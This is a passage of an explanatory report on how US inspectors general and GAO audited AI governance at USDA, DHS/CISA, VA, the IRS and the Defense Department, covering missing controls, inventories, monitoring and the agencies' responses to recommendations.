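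The inspector general made 20 recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. They included finishing the strategy documents, reconsidering staff training and resources, and updating the review process. It is unclear how many the department has carried out. A year after the audit, the department's inventory still showed an unfinished impact assessment for Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app that immigration agents were already using. The department was still putting AI into use before completing the checks, although the auditors reportedly criticized different safeguards.

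### What inspectors found at the Department of Agriculture

USDA uses AI to identify supply chain risks, estimate corn and soybean yields and make recommendations during permitting, according to GovExec's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026). The USDA inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of one department's AI governance with its controls. It covers all 82 operational uses in the department's 2024 inventory. From July 2025 to March 2026, the inspectors interviewed staff of the chief information officer and compared the department's records with federal and departmental rules.

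They checked seven requirements from M-25-21. USDA had met four.

| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | June 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Develop a compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI use case inventory | Yearly | Yes |
| Update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | December 29, 2025 | No |
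| Develop a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No |

USDA could meet each of the first four requirements by naming someone or publishing a document. Two of the three it missed also called for documents, but those policies would have told employees what they could and could not do with AI, while the strategy and compliance plan mostly describe what the department intends.

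The inspectors were fairly generous about USDA's compliance plan. The published version is dated October 2025, after the deadline, but USDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* states that the department submitted the plan to OMB in September.

USDA lacked a lasting policy on generative AI, but it had been using temporary rules since October 2023, so GovExec was a little too harsh in reporting that the department had no policy at all. *Interim Guidance on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence at USDA* (Washington, 2023) set rules to apply "while longer-term governance is put into place." USDA also had a board that reviewed proposals to use generative AI. By October 2025 the board had considered over 30 and let more than two dozen proceed to an exploration phase, according to Alvares (2025), then the department's chief data and AI officer, in *USDA AI Compliance Plan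 for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*.

### Reviews that nobody could document

Under USDA's compliance plan, the chief AI officer reviews every use in the AI inventory with the office that owns it to identify high-impact AI. USDA OIG tested this by choosing eight uses whose descriptions seemed to fit OMB's definition of high-impact AI and asking for the records showing how USDA had classified them. It found that the department "had not performed or documented its reviews as required."

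The inspectors picked the eight uses by judgment, so we can't infer how many of the other 74 had been reviewed. But they picked those most likely to be high-impact, which a careful department would have reviewed first. The inspectors did not determine whether the eight were high-impact, and the officer may have considered some of them without recording it.

If USDA had not settled which uses were high-impact, it could not know where to apply the seven minimum practices. The inspectors marked the requirement to apply them as unmet, although their fieldwork ended in March 2026, shortly before the April 3 deadline. USDA probably did not catch up in the last few days. The inspectors discussed their results with officials on April 23, and the department agreed with the recommendations in its May 7 reply and promised an assessment template by the end of September. The report does not show which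 practices were missing from which uses.

Even when USDA checked the practices, it relied heavily on the people whose work it was checking. Alvares wrote that the department was considering hiring an outside company to test its AI, and that until then the chief AI officer would rely on "evidence and testimonials from AI product leads." In March 2026 the department was still exploring the contract and had no final date.

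### What a missing authorization to operate shows

To grant an authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official reviews a package of security documents, can demand changes, and formally accepts whatever risk remains. Staff are then supposed to monitor the system continually. A 2014 USDA regulation required all the department's IT systems, including cloud services and contractor-provided systems, to have an ATO before they went into operation. Staff also had to keep the supporting records in a central database.

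USDA OIG found that 73 of the 82 AI uses had no authorization to operate (ATO) before they went into operation and did not appear in the database. The other nine were authorized, but two of them lacked required records, which left seven (9%) with both an ATO and the records.

These numbers may overstate the security problem, because an ATO covers a system and OMB counts AI by use. A department might approve a cloud platform once and then run a dozen models on it, each listed in the inventory as a separate use. AI can also be added to a system that already has approval, such as when a vendor adds a chatbot to software the department has used for years. In USDA's compliance plan, Alvares wrote that the department would work in fiscal year 2026 to identify approved systems that contained AI, and that vendors were adding generative AI so fast that USDA had trouble reviewing it. Staff sometimes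 struggled to find out which underlying model a product used.

The inspection findings do not separate AI uses that ran inside an approved system from those with no approval at all. If many of the 73 ran inside approved systems, they may have had ordinary protections such as access controls and encryption. But an official who approved a system before it contained AI did not accept the risks that the AI added. In its written response, USDA did not defend the uses on the grounds that they ran inside approved systems. It agreed to check approved systems for new AI, review the approval when it found some, and carry out a risk assessment if none had been done.

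The inspectors concluded that USDA's AI "could be vulnerable" because managers had no assurance that security controls were in place. The report describes no breach, and a missing authorization to operate (ATO) does not show that one occurred.

An ATO also doesn't show that the AI gives good answers. The approval is mainly about security, so a model that forecasts crop yields could be well protected and still be wrong. USDA red-teams some AI products before release by having volunteers from across the department try to get around the products' guardrails. Alvares reported that the volunteers found "numerous major and minor issues overlooked by traditional IT governance and testing." An agency with an ATO for every AI use would therefore still need the testing and monitoring that OMB requires for high-impact AI.

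### An inventory that counted even though nobody could verify it

USDA got a "yes" for its inventory in the table, which recorded only whether it had published one. The same report concludes that the inventory "could not be verified as complete and accurate," so a reader who saw only the table would get too favorable an impression. GAO gave agencies credit in the same way in its 2023 review.

The inspectors objected that USDA relied entirely on employees to report their own AI in response to a yearly request, most recently in September 2025. The compliance plan describes a better process, with two requests a year, a list that staff can update at any time, and data officers in each part of the department who check the entries for accuracy and consistency. Some of these steps may have been new or only planned. Either way, data officers who check entries may not notice AI that nobody reported.

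USDA OIG warned that this could allow "shadow AI," meaning tools that employees use without the IT department's approval. It did not report finding any, but its methods did not include a search of the department's networks. The 73 uses without an ATO therefore all come from USDA's list. Unlisted tools would be even less likely to have an ATO, because the people who grant approvals would not know about them.

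### Has USDA kept its promises?

The inspector general made four recommendations. USDA agreed to all of them and gave a target date for each.

| Recommendation | What USDA promised | Target date | What the inspector general needs to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory up to date | An AI checklist for all IT purchases | June 30, 2026 | A copy of the checklist |
| Assess uses for high impact | A standard assessment template, and a regulation requiring it for every AI use | September 30, 2026 | Copies of the template and the published regulation |
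| Update policies to cover AI | A review of IT policies, with revisions where necessary | December 31, 2026 | Evidence of the review and the reasons for its conclusions |
| Assess risk and decide on an ATO before AI goes on the network | A process for reviewing new and existing systems that contain AI | December 31, 2026 | Copies of the process and the related impact analysis |

The first two dates have passed, and there is no clear public sign that USDA met either. The inspector general's web page for the inspection lists the recommendations but not their status. USDA's *Directives by Category*, an online list of the department's regulations with entries up to August 5, 2026, contains no regulation on AI. Its absence doesn't establish whether USDA met the September target, and a purchasing checklist might not appear on such a list.

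The list does show that USDA missed an earlier target date of its own. In its compliance plan, the department said it had already drafted a regulation on AI, with an appendix on generative AI, and expected to publish it in fall 2025. The regulation was still not on the list in August 2026. The department did issue a regulation on managing cybersecurity risk in June 2026. This may have replaced the 2014 rule on ATOs, which is no longer on the list. It is unclear from the new regulation's title whether it covers AI.

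The head of the office responsible for all four recommendations also left in the meantime. Sam Berry stepped down as chief information officer to work on modernizing farmers' records, according to *USDA CIO Sam Berry departs role to focus on farmer record modernization* (Will, 2026). There is no evidence that the departure delayed the work.

Even if USDA meets every date, the inspector general could close the recommendations without anyone having tested the new controls, because the evidence it asks for is almost entirely documents. The checklist, for example, should catch AI that the department buys, but it could miss a model that a USDA scientist builds or a free chatbot that an employee opens in a browser. A copy of the checklist would not show how much AI it was missing, so the inspector general would have to return to find out.

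### Do controls just take longer?

One could defend USDA by arguing that offices and plans have to come first, because someone has to be in charge before the agency can write a regulation, and staff can't follow the regulation until it is written. OMB built its timetable on this idea, with the officer due first and the minimum practices last. USDA met the early deadlines and missed the later ones, as we would expect if it was working through the list in order and had fallen behind.

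Some evidence supports this view. The generative AI review board and the red team were doing real work before the inspection ended, and USDA had also programmed some of its generative AI rules into its cloud services so that software would enforce them. These are the department's own accounts, but they describe controls that the inspectors' seven requirements would not have captured. Delays can also be short. The Interior Department's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026), which sets terms for responsible use, came out in February 2026, little more than a month or two after the deadline.

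But a late start does not explain USDA's failure to follow the rule on authorizations to operate (ATOs). USDA broke that rule more often than any other, yet it was over a decade old and applied to ordinary software as well as AI, so the department did not need a chief AI officer or a new policy to follow it. A late start also does not explain why USDA had no permanent policy on generative AI. The department called its 2023 guidance interim, and almost three years later its list of regulations still included no replacement. Homeland Security had gone even longer without a plan for carrying out its 2020 strategy.

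If controls take longer to build than AI takes to deploy, a department can delay the AI until the controls are ready. Both the ATO rule and M-25-21 are written on the assumption that it will. USDA OIG concluded that the department had instead "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls." Alvares had already written in the department's compliance plan that limited funding for AI was "increasing the risk of improper deployments."

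Officers and boards can still be useful, as the Small Business Administration (SBA) shows. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026, SBA's inspector general found that the agency had not convened its AI board, finished its strategy or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. Meanwhile, SBA was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but the model was missing from its inventory. The inspector general believed the model was high-impact. SBA managers said it was not, even though it might flag people's loans as fraudulent. A working board could at least have settled the question and recorded the answer. SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to finish the board's charter and convene the board.

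SBA had neither an active AI board nor a process for identifying high-impact uses, while USDA had an active review board for generative AI but still lacked most of the controls its inspectors looked for. Comparing two agencies can't establish how much difference a board makes.

Controls also need people to operate them, and USDA may not have enough. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only on well-protected networks and under a really good risk management framework, which he said USDA had. Five months earlier, the department's inspector general had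 found that USDA did not have its minimum risk practices in place.

This was one official's opinion, and it conflicts with the department's public position. USDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes human oversight as an essential part of all its AI activities. OMB requires human oversight only for high-impact uses, and only to a suitable degree, so USDA could automate a good deal without breaking the rules. But it would first have to determine which of its uses are high-impact, and its inspectors found no record of that review.

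## What do auditors find when they examine a single AI system?

When auditors examine a single AI system, they usually find that the agency can't show how well the system works. Auditors rarely determine this themselves, because they rely mostly on documents and interviews and seldom test the AI. The most detailed public examples involve a Homeland Security tool that detects personal information, chat tools in VA's hospitals and clinics, models that help the IRS decide whom to audit, and the IRS's chat services for people who owe taxes.

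### A tool that looks for personal information

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs a service that companies and governments use to share technical details of cyber threats. Their submissions sometimes contain names, email addresses or identification numbers unrelated to the threat. A tool called Automated PII Detection flags this personally identifiable information, and an analyst removes what is unnecessary before CISA passes the details on.

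For a review published in February 2024, GAO planned to examine two AI tools, the only cybersecurity entries among the 21 uses in the department's 2022 inventory. The second was Automated Scoring and Feedback, which rates how much confidence to place in submitted threat information. Ten months into the audit, CISA staff told GAO that this tool was not AI. The department's technology office had listed it because it seemed to fit the broad definition in the 2020 executive order.

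GAO accepted CISA's account and called the inventory inaccurate. Whether the tool counts as AI is debatable, but the department should have decided before it published the entry. Its technology office had left that decision to CISA, whose staff did not understand how to get an entry removed. The tool was still in the public inventory in November 2023.

GAO then assessed the remaining tool against 11 of the 31 practices in its AI Accountability Framework, using CISA's documents and interviews with officials. CISA had fully implemented four: consulting stakeholders, defining technical specifications, complying with relevant laws and setting procedures for human supervision. It had implemented five others to varying degrees and two not at all.

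| Practice | GAO's rating | What was missing | Why it matters for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of data | Not implemented | A record of the data used to develop the tool | The tool may miss formats of names or numbers that the data left out |
| Reliability of data | Not implemented | A check that the data were accurate, complete and valid | Wrong or unrealistic examples can produce a detector that makes the same mistakes |
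| System-level documentation | Minimally implemented | Methods for testing before launch, and known limitations | Nobody can repeat the tests or tell where the tool is weak |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially implemented | Duties of every office involved | Errors can persist if nobody clearly has to fix them |
| Monitoring plan | Partially implemented | Procedures and a schedule for this particular tool | Accuracy can fall unnoticed as submissions change |
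| Clear goals | Mostly implemented | A measure of speed | Staff can't see whether better accuracy delays warnings |
| Component-level documentation | Mostly implemented | Proof that CISA had chosen the best settings | Poor settings can make a detector flag too much or too little |

The two data failures are hard to repair because the people involved had left and CISA keeps the relevant records for only three years, while the tool dates from 2015. Officials thought the developers might have used fabricated names, emails and Social Security numbers, and they considered the data adequate. They may be right, since fabricated data avoids exposing real people's details, but nobody can now check how closely it resembled real submissions.

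CISA's test records were also limited. Only two of the five test reports it gave GAO concerned the tool. One covered the human review function. The other covered the tool's performance, but CISA ran those tests after the 2018 version was in service.

GAO gave CISA the full rating for human supervision, but analysts no longer review every submission that might contain personal information. There were too many, so CISA changed the rules, and the tool now sends analysts only submissions with more than one type of personal information. GAO checked that the analysts have written procedures, but they can correct only what the tool sends them. GAO did not measure how much personal information the process missed. Its ratings describe how well CISA managed the tool, and the tool itself could be better or worse than they suggest.

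GAO now lists all eight of its recommendations as implemented, the last in January 2025, less than a year after the review. CISA uses a dashboard to track the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time from detection to release, and analysts check it monthly. CISA also has written test procedures and a monitoring plan for the tool.

GAO may have been generous in closing its recommendation to document the data used to develop the tool. In its explanation, GAO cites a document describing how outside partners' submissions reach the tool, and does not mention any recovery of the original data. CISA probably couldn't have recovered that data, but it now tests the tool on samples with varied name and number formats, which should reveal more about the tool's current accuracy than the old records would.

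GAO also closed its recommendation on checking the inventory, because guidance from October 2024 made a manager in each part of the department responsible for accuracy. Yet in January 2025 the department's inspector general reported no formal process for checking AI data. The inspector general may have gathered the evidence before the guidance came out, or may have expected more than guidance.

### Chat tools in veterans' health care

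VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. For example, a clinician can paste in a visit transcript and ask for a draft of the medical record entry.

VA's inspector general (VA OIG) began reviewing the clinical use of these tools on October 14, 2025, and finished its analysis on February 5, 2026, after losing over three weeks to a government shutdown. In January, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the Veterans Health Administration, which runs VA's hospitals and clinics, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA OIG considered this problem serious enough to announce before the review was over.

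The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in health care and IT. They do not describe testing the tools or comparing AI-written notes with what happened in the visits.

VA could not tell the inspectors how much its staff used the tools for clinical work. The best available evidence was a set of 135 prompts, or instructions for the chat tools, that employees had shared in an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing. The prompts show what some employees wanted the tools to do, but not how often employees used them that way.

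The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety. The center's AI lead described one meeting with the digital health office and attempts at contact that never led to a joint group.

The inspectors established a risk to patients but did not report any case in which a chat tool harmed one. They searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that no one was harmed, because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might record only what happened to the patient without realizing that a chat tool had written a faulty note. VA also cannot identify which records staff created with AI, so nobody can go back and check them.

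VA OIG cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documentation to show that the risk is real. The AI made things up at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of these errors were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. It also left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. These are not error rates for VA's tools, but the study also found that prompt wording affects how many errors occur, and VA does not evaluate the prompts its staff share.

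VA is much more careful with a similar product it is piloting, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. The department labels the scribe high-impact and applies the required safeguards, including testing before deployment and continued monitoring. An employee who drafts a note with a chat tool is doing much the same thing without those safeguards. The inspectors did not check whether the scribe's notes are more accurate than the chat tool's.

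VA's AI leaders defended the difference by comparing the chat tools to search engines and stressing each user's responsibility. VA OIG called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool composes new text. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." VA OIG agreed that this fits the call in M-25-21 to remove needless bureaucracy, but pointed out that the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

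In January, the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, also argued that clinicians use AI only "as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use in Veterans Health*. Under OMB's definition, however, a use can be high-impact even if a human has the final say. VA could argue instead that a draft note isn't a principal basis for any treatment decision, but then it would have to explain why it labels the scribe high-impact.

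The difference in labels also helps explain how VA could say it met the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, which applied only to uses labeled high-impact.

In May 2026, John Bartrum, the under secretary for health, agreed with two of the inspector general's three recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the other, which was to define the permissible clinical uses of the tools and who oversees them. He promised guidance on testing, impact assessments, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline, and the plan does not mention restricting clinical use in the meantime.

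VA has given the patient safety center a seat on an AI subcommittee. The center plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Department. VA OIG's web page for the review lists all three recommendations as open.

### Models that help choose which tax returns to examine

The IRS uses AI to help decide which tax returns to examine (its term for an audit) and what to look for in them. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) covered three models in use. One suggests up to three issues for examiners to check on an individual's return. Another scores the returns of corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, and a third looks for risky returns among large partnerships. The IRS was also piloting a fourth model to select individual returns.

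These models look for anomalies. The model for individual taxpayers, for instance, learns how the lines on a tax return usually relate to each other. It then calculates an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in and assigns a higher risk score the further the reported amount is from the expected one. People review the results, and examiners can ignore the suggested issues.

An unusual return can be honest, so the IRS needs to compare the models' output with what examiners find. TIGTA found that the IRS wasn't set up to do this. Four years after deploying the corporate model, the responsible division had no specific data on the results of the examinations the model led to. No examinations from the partnership model had closed. For individual returns, the IRS already recorded which issues led to a tax adjustment and the size of the adjustment, and TIGTA recommended using these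 records to refine the model.

Before deploying the models, the IRS compared the individual model with manual screening in a controlled pilot and tested the corporate model on past examination results. But it had no adequate process for checking whether the deployed models did better than the old methods. The IRS estimated that the individual model could add $26.1 million a year in tax assessments. That estimate was based on moving 14 employees from screening to examinations, so it doesn't show that the model chose better issues.

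The IRS often judges its selection methods by the no-change rate, the share of examinations that end without any change to the return. A high rate suggests that the agency is wasting staff time and burdening honest taxpayers. In its pilot, the fourth model selected returns that yielded more tax per hour of examination but also had a higher no-change rate. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model. In a measurement plan, the agency would have to decide how much extra burden on compliant taxpayers the additional revenue justifies.

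The IRS agreed with all three of TIGTA's recommendations. For two of them, it promised, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance, to create procedures for documenting how it uses examination results and how it plans to measure and monitor each model. It said it had already carried out the third, which was to combine several machine-learning methods where appropriate. On a website shared by federal inspectors general, TIGTA lists recommendations from the report as open.

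A second audit in March 2026 provided some of the missing results. The IRS had selected 82 large partnership returns from tax year 2021 with the model's help. By the end of 2025, it had closed 36 of the examinations, and 33 of those (92%) had led to no change to the return, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders*. TIGTA (2026) reported a no-change rate of 47% for all partnership returns from that tax year.

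It is too early to judge the model from these results, though they look bad. IRS managers had told TIGTA that examinations without changes tend to close sooner, so the first 36 are probably not typical. The final no-change rate could range from 40%, if all 46 remaining examinations lead to changes, to 96%, if none do. Examiners also struggle to trace money through layers of connected partnerships, so they may miss tax that a partnership owes. TIGTA called the results "preliminary" and said the IRS may need to refine its selection models further, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits duplication in partnership audits*.

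The same audit found a clearer failure in how the IRS used the model. The IRS ran the model only once for that tax year, so it never considered 2,204 qualifying returns that arrived after the cutoff date, Taxpayers for Common Sense reported. The IRS blamed limited staff and time, and agreed to develop procedures for considering large partnership returns filed throughout the year.

### Chat services for people who owe taxes

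TIGTA tested the software directly in only one of these reviews, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), which examined a chatbot and a live chat service for people with unpaid taxes or missing returns. The software was fairly simple. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI, and IRS employees staff the live chat. TIGTA does not say whether the chatbot meets OMB's definition of AI.

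In March 2025, the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found that 29 (14%) led to responses that needed improvement, such as broken links. They also typed 53 terms into the search box, and for 44 of them (83%) the chatbot either did not recognize the term or gave an insufficient answer. It did not recognize "Debit Card," and it answered some terms with computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

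The IRS could have run the same test, but it had no performance measures for either service. Its live chat statistics were also unreliable. They showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed no more than three, and listed 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 chats. TIGTA calculated that 54% of chats had gone unresolved, including those where people left before reaching an employee, but it could not give a precise figure because the data were faulty.

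User feedback could have revealed some of these problems. The chatbot asked people whether its information had helped and told them the IRS was collecting their answers to improve the service. But IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The IRS nevertheless credited chatbots with reducing demand on its phone lines and made the live chat permanent in June 2025.

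The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations and said it had already acted on four. It said it had fixed the broken links and inadequate answers and had asked its vendor to add a search box in Spanish. It promised less on measurement, saying only that it would "identify options" for validating its data, look for potential performance measures, and then make recommendations.

### Where do the failures lie?

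| System | Did auditors test the output? | Main failure they found | What is known about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's detection tool | No | Lost development data and thin test records | CISA now tracks false detections |
| VA's chat tools | No | No safeguards for clinical use and no way to trace errors | Error rates from an outside study only |
| IRS examination models | No | No routine comparison with examination results | Early, probably unrepresentative results for one model |
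| IRS collection chatbot | Yes | No performance measures | Inadequate responses to 44 of 53 search terms |

Most of the failures auditors documented were in how agencies monitored and managed the AI. Data problems were central at CISA, and faulty statistics made the IRS's live chat hard to evaluate. Auditors found little wrong with the models themselves, partly because they seldom tested them, so the audits don't show that the models work well. When TIGTA tried the chatbot, it quickly found faults.

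If VA replaced its chat tools with more accurate ones, clinicians would probably put fewer errors into medical records, but VA still couldn't trace the errors that remained.

In these cases, auditors could find serious gaps without looking inside a model, so the opacity of AI models, an obstacle that GAO's framework emphasizes, mattered little. Without having to explain a model's reasoning, VA could learn a lot by marking AI-written notes, and the IRS by linking each examination result to the model that suggested the case.

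These audits cover eight systems, counting each model and chat tool separately, while agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. The auditors did not choose the eight at random, so we can't use them to estimate how many other federal systems have similar problems. They are better evidence of how safeguards can fail. VA, for example, had a working process for high-impact AI but did not apply it to chat tools it had made available across the department. None of the eight systems helps officers decide whom to arrest or deport, so these audits don't show how well AI works for those decisions.

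## Does the Pentagon carry out its own responsible AI policy?

By April 2026, almost four years after publishing its responsible AI plan, the Defense Department had finished 35 of the plan's 64 tasks, a little over half. The office that coordinates the plan had filled three of its ten authorized positions. There is much less public evidence about how well the department's AI works, because GAO surveyed the organizations behind only ten uses of it.

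### A policy the department wrote for itself

The Defense Department wrote its own AI safeguards and started earlier than civilian agencies, which got theirs from OMB. In February 2020, ten months before the first executive order on AI use across the government, the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for military AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means roughly that the people who work with a system understand how it was built, and "governable" that they can detect unintended behavior and shut the system off.

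The deputy secretary followed in May 2021 with six tenets, or priority areas, for putting the principles into practice, including governance. In June 2022 the department published an implementation plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divides the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigns each to a part of the department. The department calls the overall approach Responsible AI.

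GAO notes that the department is also exempt from the AI use case inventory, so outsiders can't track its risk labels from year to year the way Das and colleagues did for civilian agencies. Audits therefore make up much more of the public evidence about the department than they do for those agencies.

Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. They were still collecting information and thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. That looks low for a department with three million military and civilian personnel, even allowing for differences in how agencies count, because NASA once listed 390.

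### What GAO asked in its 2026 review

GAO published its review of responsible AI at the Defense Department on October 14, 2026, after two years of work. A Senate committee report on the 2025 defense authorization bill had called for the review. GAO set out to describe the department's guidance on using AI responsibly, how far the department had implemented that guidance, and who oversees it.

The auditors surveyed ten of the department's services and agencies, which it calls components, about one AI use each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that work on intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The uses included automatic target recognition, which picks out possible targets in sensor data, and agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks with little supervision.

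| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Requirements for the use that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |

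As at the Department of Agriculture, oversight bodies were more common than evidence of working controls. The most serious result is probably that four uses had no requirements matching the tenets, since military testers generally check a system against its formal requirements. Such a system could pass its tests without anyone having checked what the tenets cover. The answers on monitoring are harder to interpret, because "don't know" could mean that nobody had planned any monitoring, or only that the respondent hadn't seen the plan.

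GAO warned that the ten AI uses it summarized can't represent the whole department. The survey closed on August 14, 2025, five months before a new AI strategy changed the department's priorities, although GAO updated its summaries of the ten uses through March 2026.

The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that contractors disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Better paperwork would not remove either obstacle. The Marine Corps' problem matters a good deal because the department does so much of its intelligence and combat work on classified networks. Even where the department's main Responsible AI toolkit is available, using it is voluntary.

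### A small central office and a council that stopped meeting

Under the 2022 plan, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides policy, guidance and tools, while the Pentagon's components do most of the implementing and find their own staff for it. One of the first lines of effort the components completed was naming or hiring people to lead their Responsible AI work.

This is a reasonable way to run a very large organization, since the Navy knows its own missions better than a central office does. But the components still need to share what they learn and settle who does what. The Responsible AI Working Council has had that job since May 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk management.

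Officials from four components told GAO that, while the council was not meeting, they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and struggled to find out how other components had built theirs. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter to set its members' responsibilities or how often they meet, and GAO concluded that it could stop meeting again.

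Understaffing may help explain the lapse. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten positions for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled "just three of 10" by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the others while CDAO was restructuring. The department's components have their own Responsible AI leads, but the Air Force and Joint Staff complaints suggest that the components can't simply make up for a weak central office.

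The department has also fallen behind its own schedule. It had planned to complete 56% of the lines of effort by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% by the end of 2025 and 84% by the end of 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). By April 2026 it had completed 35, or just under 55%, which was one short of the target for September 2024. To reach 84% on time, it would have had to finish another 19 in about five months.

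These percentages are the only measure of progress, and a crude one, because they give a training course the same weight as a testing program. Bureaucracy Times reported that CDAO had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was being put into practice. CDAO could therefore count finished tasks but couldn't tell whether they had made any system more trustworthy.

### Why GAO turned to Congress

GAO recommended that CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's workforce needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, and both are still open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce.

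The likely reason is that the department didn't finish the work GAO recommended after finding similar problems in 2022 and 2023. The department had agreed with those recommendations, at least in part.

| Source | Recommendation | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, March 2022 | Define the roles of the services and other offices that collaborate on AI | Open; officials expect to finish by April 2027 |
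| GAO, December 2023 | Assign responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce | Open; planned for March 2027 |
| GAO, December 2023 | Set a timeline for that work | Open; the department planned to label AI jobs in its personnel data by September 2026 |
| GAO, December 2023 | Make the department's workforce plan consistent with its strategic plans on AI | Partly addressed |

A reorganization undid progress on the 2022 recommendation. The deputy secretary had told officials to issue a charter for CDAO by June 1, 2022. The charter was still a draft two years later, when the department's inspector general was examining CDAO. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) was also meant to cover how CDAO buys and develops AI, but the evaluators limited it to policy because that work was so far behind.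 Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policies. Officials at both CDAO and the chief information officer's office said the missing policy had caused confusion about CDAO's responsibilities.

The inspector general made two recommendations, and CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed. CDAO met the first by producing an overdue plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. The second was to issue the charter and an accompanying instruction. The charter came out in November 2024, but it needed rewriting nine months later, when the deputy secretary moved CDAO to a different part of the department. In August 2026, officials told GAO that they were still coordinating the update, along with a directive on the components' roles. If that directive is the instruction the inspector general recommended, the second recommendation has not been fully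 met.

The workforce problem is more basic. In 2023, GAO found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. It had defined AI work roles but had not made anyone responsible for entering them in its personnel systems. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the department then lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analyzing the effects. Without AI roles recorded in its personnel systems, it would have had trouble counting the AI specialists who left.

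The department did better on GAO's other 2022 recommendations. It agreed to all seven, and GAO has closed six as implemented. One of the six called for guidance that would monitor accountability for AI work and include performance indicators. GAO closed it after the department published a strategy and a process for developing such measures. In 2026 CDAO still had no metrics for Responsible AI, but the recommendation covered AI in general, so closing it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

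CDAO now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, as the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once did. Senior defense officials had reportedly complained that the unit lost influence under that arrangement. Congress then required its director to report directly to the secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

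### What "responsible AI" has meant since January 2026

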